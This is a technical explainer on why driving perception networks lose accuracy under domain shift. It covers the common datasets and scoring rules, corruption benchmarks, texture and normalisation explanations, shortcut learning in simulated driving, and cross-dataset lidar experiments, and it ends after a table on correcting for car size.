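# Why driving perception networks fail on unfamiliar data, and how training and test domains are compared

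## Perception networks, domains and the ways data can shift

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns a vehicle's raw sensor data into a description of where other cars and people are, which surfaces are free and where the lanes run. The rest of an automated driving system uses that description to decide when to steer and brake. To train the network, engineers collect recordings, pay people to label them with the right answers, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. What the network can do therefore depends on where, when and with which sensors the recordings were made. Researchers call that set of conditions a domain. A network can score well in the domain of its training data and far worse in another city, in a winter it wasn't trained on or with a different camera.

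*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes modular driving systems, where perception is a separate component, from end-to-end systems, where one network maps sensor data to driving actions. Hybrids that keep the modules but train them together are currently popular in research. All three types learn from data, so they can all fail on unfamiliar data.

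### Inputs and outputs

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes test cars that are typical of research vehicles. Each carries six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The cameras take 1600 by 900 pixel images twelve times a second, capturing colour and texture but not depth. The lidar returns up to 1.4 million points a second, at distances of up to 70 m and with an accuracy of about 2 cm. Radar reaches further and measures speed directly, but its returns are sparser and less precise.

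From this input, networks produce several kinds of output. In pixel labelling, or semantic segmentation, the network assigns every pixel a class such as road, person or sky. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. A 3D box takes seven numbers: three for the position of the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The largest detection networks have grown, and *STELLAR* (2026) covers models of up to 500 million parameters, trained on more than 50 million driving examples.

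Lane detection traces the markings and edges that bound each lane. For *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) had annotators sort these into eight main categories, including kerbs and crosswalks, and mark the drivable area. Marking the drivable area is harder than it sounds because the lane a car occupies and the lane it could move into look the same but get different labels. Online mapping, a related task, draws lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings as lines on an overhead map.

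### Six datasets that recur

- Cityscapes: Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, labelled 5,000 camera images finely and 20,000 coarsely, from 50 mostly German cities, with no heavy rain or snow.
- BDD100K: Yu and colleagues gathered 100,000 forty-second videos from drivers across the United States, in varied weather and about equally by day and by night.
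- KITTI: Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, drove stereo cameras and a lidar around one mid-size German city, Karlsruhe, and the rural roads and highways near it.
- nuScenes: Caesar and colleagues recorded 1,000 twenty-second scenes in Boston and Singapore, some in rain or at night.
- Waymo Open: Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, released 1,150 twenty-second scenes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five lidars and five cameras.
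- ACDC: Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, labelled 4,006 Swiss images, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each with a clear-weather daytime picture of the same scene.

Driving images take a long time to label. A finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, and an ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average. This is a large part of why researchers want to predict accuracy without labels.

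### Scoring the outputs

The usual score for pixel labelling is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, count the pixels that the network labelled correctly (true positives, TP), those it wrongly gave to the class (false positives, FP) and those it missed (false negatives, FN). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Suppose 1,000 pixels in a test set show pedestrians. The network labels 900 pixels as pedestrian, 700 of them correctly. So TP = 700, FP = 200, FN = 300, and IoU = 700 / 1,200, or about 58%.

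Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes, of which Cityscapes and ACDC have 19. Every class counts equally, however few pixels it has. If the IoU for riders fell from 60% to 3% and nothing else changed, mIoU would fall by only 57/19 = 3 points, so a small change in mIoU can hide a near-total failure on one class. As a low baseline, Cordts and colleagues gave each pixel position its most common training label in every image, which scores about 10%.

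Detection needs a different score because the number of boxes a network outputs depends on the confidence threshold for keeping a box. At each threshold, precision is the share of output boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that a box matches. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean AP over classes.

What counts as a match varies between benchmarks. KITTI's image benchmark requires a predicted box to overlap the true one with an IoU above 50%. If the same rule is applied on the ground plane to a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, a box of the right size but 1 m too far forward shares 6 m² with the true box, out of a union of 10 m², and passes with an IoU of 0.6. A box for a pedestrian half a metre across, misplaced by the same distance, has an IoU of zero. Caesar and colleagues' nuScenes benchmark therefore matches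 boxes by the distance between their centres, and averages the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Measuring how much accuracy is lost between datasets requires the same scoring rule on both, so subtracting a nuScenes mAP from a KITTI one does not give the loss.

### One distribution, or two

The standard way to estimate a network's accuracy on new data is to test it on labelled data kept out of training. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car supplier Bosch, spells out the assumption behind this method: training and test examples must be independent draws from one fixed probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is the sensor input and Y the correct output. If they are, the network's average score on a large test set is close to its average over everything else P could produce, but that score implies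 nothing about its accuracy on data from a different distribution.

Driving data poorly fits the assumption that samples are independent and drawn from the same distribution. The 40,000 labelled frames in nuScenes were taken at two per second from 1,000 scenes, covering roughly 5 km² of streets in two cities. They therefore provide a sample of only two for measuring how accuracy varies between cities. KITTI's training and test sets share no sequences, which avoids near-duplicates across the sets, but both were recorded in and around Karlsruhe.

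In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) measured how overlap between training and test locations affects online mapping scores. About 80% of nuScenes validation samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. When they retrained existing networks on new splits with no streets shared between training and test, MapTRv2, one of the best, dropped from 72.7 mAP to 26.2. It averaged 21.4 when whole districts of Singapore were left out of training. On Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six US cities, another network, StreamMapNet, scored 60.8 on the original split, 52.6 on separate streets and 46.6 on cities absent from its training data.

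The best evidence that the original scores reflect memorised streets comes from a side experiment, in which adding more frames from the same drives raised MapTRv2's nuScenes score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the separated split. A network trained on the original split also drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image.

Mapping may be an extreme case, since lane lines don't move. *Polymap* (2025) argues that shared streets should not matter for object detection, because different cars and people occupy them each time. The effect does seem likely to be smaller there, though Lilja and colleagues list 3D object detection among the fields where others have found the same leak. Mapping researchers have begun to switch to geographically separated splits. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the separated split by default, and *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer,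 Pechinger and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different geographic split, lists camera-only methods at 34 to 40 mAP.

Cityscapes puts each city wholly in one split, but this does not control for season. When Cordts and colleagues scored a network on subsets of the test images, scores differed by less than 1.5 points with the region and size of the city, while images from the end of the year scored 3.8 points above the whole test set. They suspect that the softer light of cloudy autumn days explains the higher score. The recordings stop before winter, so no split of Cityscapes can test how a network performs in snow.

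### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the target distribution, which is the distribution of the data the network will process in use. Ullrich and colleagues classify these shifts by which part of P(X, Y) changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the right answer for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the model should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of shift with a detector trained on 30,000 daytime images. It scored 30.6 AP on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images, an accuracy drop (training-domain accuracy minus target-domain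 accuracy) of 7 points. A second detector, trained on 30,000 non-daytime images, scored only 25.3 on the same non-daytime test. So only about 1.7 points of the drop come from training on the wrong data, and most of it occurs because dark images are harder for any detector. Separating these two causes requires a second detector trained on the target domain, because the accuracy drop combines them.

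Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the appearance of each class stays the same. The number of people per image, for example, averages 7.0 in Cityscapes and 0.8 in KITTI. Suppose a pedestrian and a post are equally likely to appear as a dim upright shape. If the training data has one pedestrian for every nine posts, the best estimate is a 10% chance that the shape is a pedestrian. In a city centre with equal numbers of each, the chance is 50%, and a network still using the training ratio will miss people.

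In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes. For example, nuScenes covers Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and Singapore, where it drives on the left. A car turning into an empty two-lane side street should enter the right-hand lane in Boston and the left-hand lane in Singapore. An image of the street taken from the car isn't enough to determine the correct lane, however high its quality, unless it contains a sign or marking that identifies the country.

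Real changes usually combine several types of shift. The first snow changes how the road looks, reduces the number of cyclists and covers the lane markings. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that the types are of limited practical use, because nobody can observe the process that generates driving data, and that recognising a shift matters more than naming it. That is probably true for monitoring a vehicle, but the types still matter when choosing a remedy. More night images can help a network handle darkness, but adding images from Singapore will not give it information about which country it is in.

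### Conditions in the world and data from the sensor

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions it is designed for, including weather, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two distributions that are easy to confuse. The ODD distribution describes how often such conditions occur in the world, in terms a person would use, such as rain, dusk, a junction or a cyclist. The sensor data distribution is over pixels or lidar points, and it depends on both the ODD distribution and the sensor.

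A new camera changes the distribution of sensor data without changing the world, whereas a change in the world normally changes the sensor data too. Engineers can write down the operational design domain (ODD) but not the possible combinations of pixels, which are practically endless. The network, however, receives only pixels. If the ODD permits rain but all the rainy training recordings show daytime drizzle, a car driving in heavy rain can be well inside its ODD and still produce images unlike any in its training set.

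The distinction belongs to a larger scheme of what the Bosch group calls safety concerns, the underlying sources of a weakness in a network. A triggering condition activates the weakness, the network gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then do something dangerous. In their example, training included no signs like a certain stop sign (the concern), the car meets one (the trigger), the network misses it (the wrong output), and the car does not stop (the hazard). *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) listed nine concerns. The 2024 paper lists fourteen, in four groups covering the open world, the data, the network's characteristics, and evaluation.

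Two of the fourteen are about shift. Distributional shift over time comes mainly from changes in the world, such as changing seasons, new fashions and ageing sensors. For example, when electric scooters appear on streets but not in the training data, a detector generally classifies their riders as pedestrians. Domain mismatch comes from how developers obtained and processed the data, for example with a different camera, in a different region or in a simulator. Some countermeasures, such as drift detection, work for both. The distinction matters because developers can fix a mismatch by collecting other data, but they can't control how the world changes.

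A mismatch between the training data and the target domain makes the network perform worse in that domain, while a mismatch in the test data makes the performance estimate wrong. Often both sets come from the same recordings, and then testing cannot reveal the harm done in training. Suppose a network scores 75 mIoU on dry roads and 45 in snow, but the test set contains only dry roads. The reported score is 75. If the team adds snowy training images that raise the snow score to 65 and lower the dry-road score to 74, the reported score falls by one point, and a team that relies on it will discard the better network.

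### Coping with unfamiliar data and recognising it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is how accurate a network stays on data unlike its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is recognising that an input is unlike the training data. In fog, for example, generalisation means still finding the pedestrian, while detection means reporting that the image is unfamiliar. A system can do either without the other. Detection is applied to one input at a time, whereas a domain distance compares two whole datasets.

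Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. One family checks whether the network's internal features lie far from those of the training data, and the other checks whether the network is unsure which known class to pick. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used a feature-based detector to spot dogs. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because dogs share most of the features that distinguish cats from trucks. The images were small photographs of single objects, so the score does not carry over to road scenes, but the same problem could occur there.

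A network cannot correctly classify an object outside its list of classes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a network trained on urban traffic. Researchers call this semantic shift, and the right goal here is to detect that the object is unfamiliar. They disagree about covariate shift, where the appearance of the data changes. Some hold that a network should cope with every such change, and that detectors should flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) opposes this view, arguing that some changes of appearance leave the task without a well-defined answer.

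ACDC supports that second view. Some parts of its images were so obscured that annotators could label them with certainty only after checking the clear-weather picture of the same place or the surrounding video. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded those regions in a separate mask and added a score that rewards a network for low confidence inside it.

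## Controlled experiments: changing one thing and watching accuracy fall

When a network scores lower in a new place, it is usually hard to tell why, because the buildings, camera, season and traffic have all changed at once. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, where accuracy fell by up to 62.9% at night. But BDD100K was recorded in the United States and ACDC in Switzerland, with different cameras, so darkness explains only part of the drop.

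A controlled experiment changes one factor in a scene and keeps everything else the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from that factor. Researchers do this by distorting existing images and lidar scans, or by editing scenes in a simulator. They can also keep the distortion the same and change one thing about the network or its training, to test explanations of why accuracy falls.

### Corrupting the test images

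*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tests object detectors on 15 artificial corruptions taken from an earlier benchmark for image classifiers. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital faults (such as heavy JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity, so every test image yields 75 corrupted copies with the same labels. Networks may not be trained on any of the 15, so the benchmark measures accuracy on corruptions that are new to them.

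If P(c, s) is the average precision under corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption is

mPC = (1/75) × the sum of P(c, s) over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities,

and dividing mPC by the accuracy on clean images gives the share of accuracy that the detector keeps.

The accuracy of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, fell by about two thirds, from 36.4 AP on clean Cityscapes images to 12.2 on corrupted ones. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, it fell by half, from 36.3 to 18.2. One likely reason for the difference is that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

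Michaelis and colleagues also varied the detector. A detector has a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into boxes. The largest backbone they tried in Faster R-CNN added 5.0 points on clean COCO images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. A more elaborate head, Cascade R-CNN, added 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. They infer that no head can recover much from features that a corruption has damaged.

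The size of the change in pixel values was a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Across corruption types, larger pixel changes went with slightly *more* retained accuracy (a correlation of 0.45). Fog alters almost every pixel but leaves local structure in place, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels and does drastic damage. This weakens the case for comparing two datasets by subtracting their pixel values, which is the simplest method.

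### Newer detectors, and lidar

Newer networks have only partly fixed the problem. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 76 pixel-labelling networks and 61 detectors, mostly on everyday photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test images has risen, but worst-case accuracy under corruption has risen more slowly. Among the pixel-labelling networks, those with transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, were significantly more robust than those with convolutional backbones, which apply small local filters. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four newer detectors (YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR) lost accuracy steadily as the corruption became more severe.

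The same severity level can change an image by different amounts, depending on the software tool and the distortion. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly 59 distortions from three tools change an image. Two of the tools offer a "Gaussian blur" with levels from 1 to 5. At level 1, one visibly blurs the image and the other leaves it unchanged. Some scales also don't rise in order. Elastic transform, which warps the image, changes it more at level 2 than at level 5. It also moves the objects without moving their labels, so some of the measured loss comes from misplaced labels. A detector's 20% loss at severity 3 therefore means little unless the tool and the distortion are named.

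For lidar, the corruptions delete points, add noise to their positions or simulate the effect of weather on the laser beam. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) list results on nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of nuScenes. The table gives mAP, averaged over five severities, for a camera detector (BEVFormer), a lidar detector (CenterPoint) and their own detector, RoboDistill, which fuses both sensors. BEVFormer and CenterPoint are several years old.

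| Corruption | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | RoboDistill (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 68.6 |
| Lidar field of view partly lost | not applicable | 20.8 | 47.3 |

Lidar models lose little accuracy in simulated snow, while camera models lose far more. This doesn't establish that real snow affects cameras more. Different code corrupts the images and the point clouds, and nobody has calibrated the severity levels against actual snowfall, so the simulated snow may simply be harsher for cameras.

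RoboDistill's small losses also need a caveat, because Song and colleagues pretrained its image network on driving images distorted with every corruption type in the test. In a comparison on corrupted KITTI data, average precision for cars in simulated rain was 56.8 without this pretraining and 86.8 with it. Scores like these show how well a network can do on disturbances that its developers anticipated, rather than how robust it is to unfamiliar ones. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that training a classifier on one kind of corruption did not help it with other kinds. Even RoboDistill lost 23 points when part of the lidar's field of view was missing, probably because no training can restore measurements that the sensor never made.

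Other recent results lie between these extremes. *MambaFusion* (2026), another camera and lidar detector, scores 74.9 mAP on clean nuScenes data and 68.5 on average across 20 corruptions. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method for making lidar detectors more robust. The method raised the score of SECOND, an established detector, from 62.2 to 67.1 AP on corrupted KITTI scans. On another dataset, ONCE, it lowered a different detector's pedestrian score from 4.2 to 3.9, but that detector found almost no pedestrians with or without the method.

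### Texture instead of shape

A person can recognise a car through falling snow because its outline is still visible. Networks often can't, and one explanation is that they have learned to recognise cars by surface texture instead. Training reinforces any pattern that separates cars from everything else in the training images. Texture is easy to learn because every small patch of the car contains some of it, while learning an outline requires combining distant parts of the image. If a network depends on texture, then noise, snowflakes and compression should reduce its accuracy sharply, because they destroy fine patterns but leave large shapes intact.

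In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or texture. They made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always identified the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs mostly identified the texture. The researchers then gave each training image a random texture using style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting, so that shape was the only dependable cue. Networks trained on these images relied more on shape and were more robust to corruptions.

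Michaelis and colleagues ran the same intervention on detection. They trained Faster R-CNN three times on Cityscapes, changing only the training images.

| Training images | Clean AP | AP under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 52% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47% |

Adding the repainted images raised accuracy under corruption by 41%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Reliance on texture is therefore probably one cause of the losses, but it can't be the only one, since the improved detector still lost more than half of its accuracy. The experiment also doesn't fully isolate the effect of shape. Repainting changes colours and contrast as well as texture, so part of the gain may come from the greater variety of the training images.

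### Normalisation statistics fixed in training

Another cause lies in a routine piece of network arithmetic. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network so that they stay in a convenient range. For a feature value x, the layer computes

x′ = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. When training ends, the software freezes them at their long-run averages, and the network applies those to every image from then on.

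Suppose a feature responds to edges, and that on clear training images it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The outline of a pedestrian produces a value of 18. If we leave out γ and β, the layer turns this into (18 − 10) / 4 = 2, a strong signal. Now suppose fog halves the contrast of the whole image, so that the outline produces 9 and the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The frozen statistics from the clear images give (9 − 10) / 4 = −0.25, so the next layer receives a value slightly below average and the pedestrian's signal is almost lost. The feature still contains the information, since statistics taken from the foggy images would give (9 − 5) / 2 = 2, the same as before.

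One can isolate this mechanism by replacing μ and σ while keeping every learned weight fixed. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) did this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, computing the new statistics from unlabelled corrupted images. The error of a standard classifier fell from 76.7 to 62.2, on a scale where AlexNet, an early network, has an error of 100. That is a large gain without labels or retraining, though most of the error remained. They used single-object photographs, so the size of the effect could differ in driving scenes.

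Transformers usually normalise each input by its own statistics, so they have no training statistics to freeze. This may help explain their better results under corruption, but *SemSegBench & DetecBench* did not test that explanation separately.

### Shortcuts from context

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data for the wrong reason. It often uses the background or objects that happen to appear alongside the thing that matters. Suppose that in every training example, a construction site blocks the lane, a warning sign stands in front of it, and the car changes lanes. A network could learn "go round whatever blocks the lane" or "change lanes at this sign". Both rules fit every example, and they lead to different actions only in a scene that has just the sign or just the blockage.

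*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) built such scenes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The benchmark has 200 routes in 100 pairs, averaging 219 m per route. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One uses a standard CARLA situation or an ordinary stretch of road, and the other adds an unfamiliar element from one of 17 new scenario classes. The researchers tested seven learned driving systems, running each three times. Six receive camera images, and one of those, TransFuser++, also uses lidar. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator.

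The systems' success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the shifted routes than on the matching unshifted routes. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 97.0% of the unshifted routes and 95.3% of the shifted ones, so the shifted routes are solvable. The next table shows the relative change in score, by type of shift, for the four systems that drove best on familiar routes. The score is the harmonic mean of success rate and CARLA's driving score.

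| Type of shift | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour needed, e.g. waiting at a fully blocked road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down or stop, e.g. an animal crossing | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Harmless distraction, e.g. roadworks in another lane | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |

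The top row overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. For the blocked roads and for pedestrians walking in the lane, the unshifted partner route has no obstacle, so the shifted route is harder as well as less familiar. The comparison can't separate the two effects. The steering and slowing tests isolate unfamiliarity better because the partner route usually requires the same manoeuvre in front of a familiar object.

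The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from the construction sites, where the researchers removed one item at a time. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, and that of SimLingo, which uses a single camera and a language model, fell from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed but the sign stayed, even though it was given the exact position of everything on the road. It also swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox was where a cone would normally be.

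### Perception errors and planning errors

*Fail2Drive* scores whole driving systems, so its drops don't measure the lost accuracy of perception networks alone. PlanT 2.0 has perfect perception by construction, yet its overall score fell by 25.0% under shift, more than that of any system with real sensor input. Planning alone can evidently cause losses this large.

For the other systems, Gerstenecker and colleagues looked at individual runs. At one fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path but still planned to drive on at full speed, which is a planning error. With some unfamiliar obstacles, the object was clearly visible in the lidar data but the network drew no box around it, which is a perception error. HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if the animal had visible, human-like legs. Compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles often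 went undetected or were misclassified.

Perception errors don't always cause bad driving. When a familiar car was parked at an odd angle, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted the angle at which CARLA normally parks cars, but TransFuser++ sometimes still got past safely. Similarly, Abrecht and colleagues point out that if a network mistakes a new type of road sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

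The scoring rules can also mislead. When stop signs had stickers or snow on them, the share of runs in which SimLingo committed a stopping offence rose from 6% to 33%. It had recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which the simulator counts as an offence.

### Equal scores, different networks

TransFuser++ and SimLingo scored almost the same on familiar routes, at 80.8 and 80.9, but scored 67.5 and 62.2 on shifted routes. Similarly, Michaelis and colleagues tested two detectors that scored 40.1 and 40.4 AP on clean COCO images but 22.3 and 20.1 on corrupted ones.

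Even networks with the same design can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained image classifiers that were identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracies were much further apart on some kinds of corrupted images.

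The researchers call the cause underspecification. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data equally well and get the same test score, but they behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. The random seed determines which of these settings training produces. In the construction example, one copy of the network might learn to react to the blockage and another to the sign, and no test on ordinary construction sites would show which cue each copy had learned.

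Underspecification also limits what any comparison of datasets can predict. A domain distance computed from the data alone is the same for both copies, although their accuracy falls by different amounts. At best, such a distance can predict the typical drop for a kind of network. Predicting the drop for a particular network requires information about that network.

### Do artificial corruptions stand in for real weather?

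A corruption benchmark measures how much a given disturbance lowers accuracy, but not how often that disturbance occurs on real roads. mPC gives snow the same weight as heavy JPEG compression, so a network gets the same score whether it will be used in Phoenix or Oslo. To estimate the average loss in use, a team would need to know how common each condition is on its routes, and the artificial disturbances would need to resemble the real ones.

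In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took many pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes and scored each on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC images of real fog, night, rain and snow. They then correlated the two sets of scores.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
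| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers needn't collect images of real shifts. That seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.76 means that the artificial scores account for about 58% of the variation between networks in real conditions. For fog the figure is only 12%. The poor match for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter, not darker. Oddly, artificial frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice, tracks real fog better than artificial fog does, so a corruption can evidently rank networks well without looking much like the real condition. These correlations measure only ranking, so a benchmark could put every network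 in the right order and still be far out on how much accuracy each one loses.

Michaelis and colleagues used BDD100K to test whether their repainted training images, which help with artificial corruptions, also help with real shifts. A detector trained on clear-weather images scored 27.8 AP in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Adding repainted images raised the snow score to 24.2. Rain made little difference with or without the repainted images, perhaps because many "rainy" images show only wet roads. For a detector trained on daytime images, adding repainted images raised the night score from 21.5 to 22.5. These gains of 3% in snow and 5% at night are much smaller than the 41% gain on artificial corruptions.

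The one-point gain at night may be better than it looks. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of day and night detectors, training on the wrong images accounted for only about 1.7 points of the night-time drop. If the same holds here, one point is a good part of what any remedy could recover.

The gains were much larger on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the original Cityscapes scenes. The simulation uses a physical model in which light from an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its strength, so at β = 0.02 per metre an object 50 m away keeps 37% of its contrast. As β rose from 0.005 to 0.01 and 0.02, the ordinary detector fell from 36.4 AP in clear conditions to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. Adding repainted images to the training data raised the score in the thickest fog from 18.7 to 26.2. This fog is more realistic but still artificial, although Michaelis and colleagues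 list it among natural distortions.

Simulated weather can also leave out effects that matter. Snow simulations mostly model the flakes in the air and ignore the snow on the cars. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors trained in clear weather on scans from real snowfall, in which snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the points. Deleting the snowflake points raised average precision by a mean of 6.7%, so the falling snow did reduce accuracy. Yet with or without the deletion, accuracy rose as the snowfall got heavier, mainly because cars in the heavy-snow scans returned more lidar points. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow made the cars larger and covered their shiny surfaces with a layer that scatters light back to the sensor. They haven't confirmed this, and the scenes may differ in other ways.

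Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, add iced-over sensors and water droplets to the list of effects that simulations leave out. They also recorded real snow and fog in Beijing to compare with simulated versions. Better simulation can close some of the gap. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined physical constraints with learning from real snow and rain scans, and detectors trained on the simulated data performed about as well as detectors trained on real data.

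## Comparisons across datasets: new cities, weather and sensors

Researchers train a network on one real dataset and test it on another to measure how much accuracy it loses in a new city with a new camera. Controlled experiments don't show this loss. Many factors differ between the two datasets, including the labelling rules, so researchers have to work out afterwards what caused a drop in accuracy.

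### Car size, from Karlsruhe to California

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on all five: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo, Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft (Palo Alto). They converted the datasets to KITTI's format and scored only cars, requiring an IoU above 0.7. Accuracy fell sharply when detectors were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. For unobstructed cars within 30 m, the easiest group, a PointRCNN detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9 AP on Waymo, compared with 85.3 for one trained on Waymo.

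To find the cause, the researchers first relaxed the matching rule. On KITTI, once the required IoU fell below 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. These detectors were therefore finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes around them. The researchers then gave every roughly located car its true length, width and height, without changing its position or heading. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1.

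A lidar measures only the near sides of a car, so the network estimates how far the box extends behind them based on the cars in its training data. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about 5 m long, while in Germany it was a compact about 4 m long. Small errors in length, width and height combine to lower the IoU. Suppose a car measures 4.0 by 1.8 by 1.5 m and the network draws a box of 4.6 by 2.0 by 1.7 m around it. Seen from above, the IoU is 7.2 / 9.2 = 0.78, which counts as a match. In three dimensions it is 10.8 / 15.6 = 0.69, which counts as a miss. This is consistent with the KITTI detector's much better result on Waymo when scored from above (45.2 AP).

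The true sizes of cars aren't available on the road, so Wang and colleagues also tried corrections that need less information. Adding the difference in mean car size between the datasets to the predicted boxes often made the 3D score worse, because the predictions had already moved part of the way towards the new sizes. It worked better to stretch or shrink each labelled car in the training data, both its box and the lidar points inside it, by the mean difference and then fine-tune the detector on the altered scenes. As a third correction, they fine-tuned the detector on ten labelled scenes from the target dataset.

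| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Training cars resized | Ten target scenes | True sizes inserted | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 82.5 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 38.1 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 13.4 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 82.5 |

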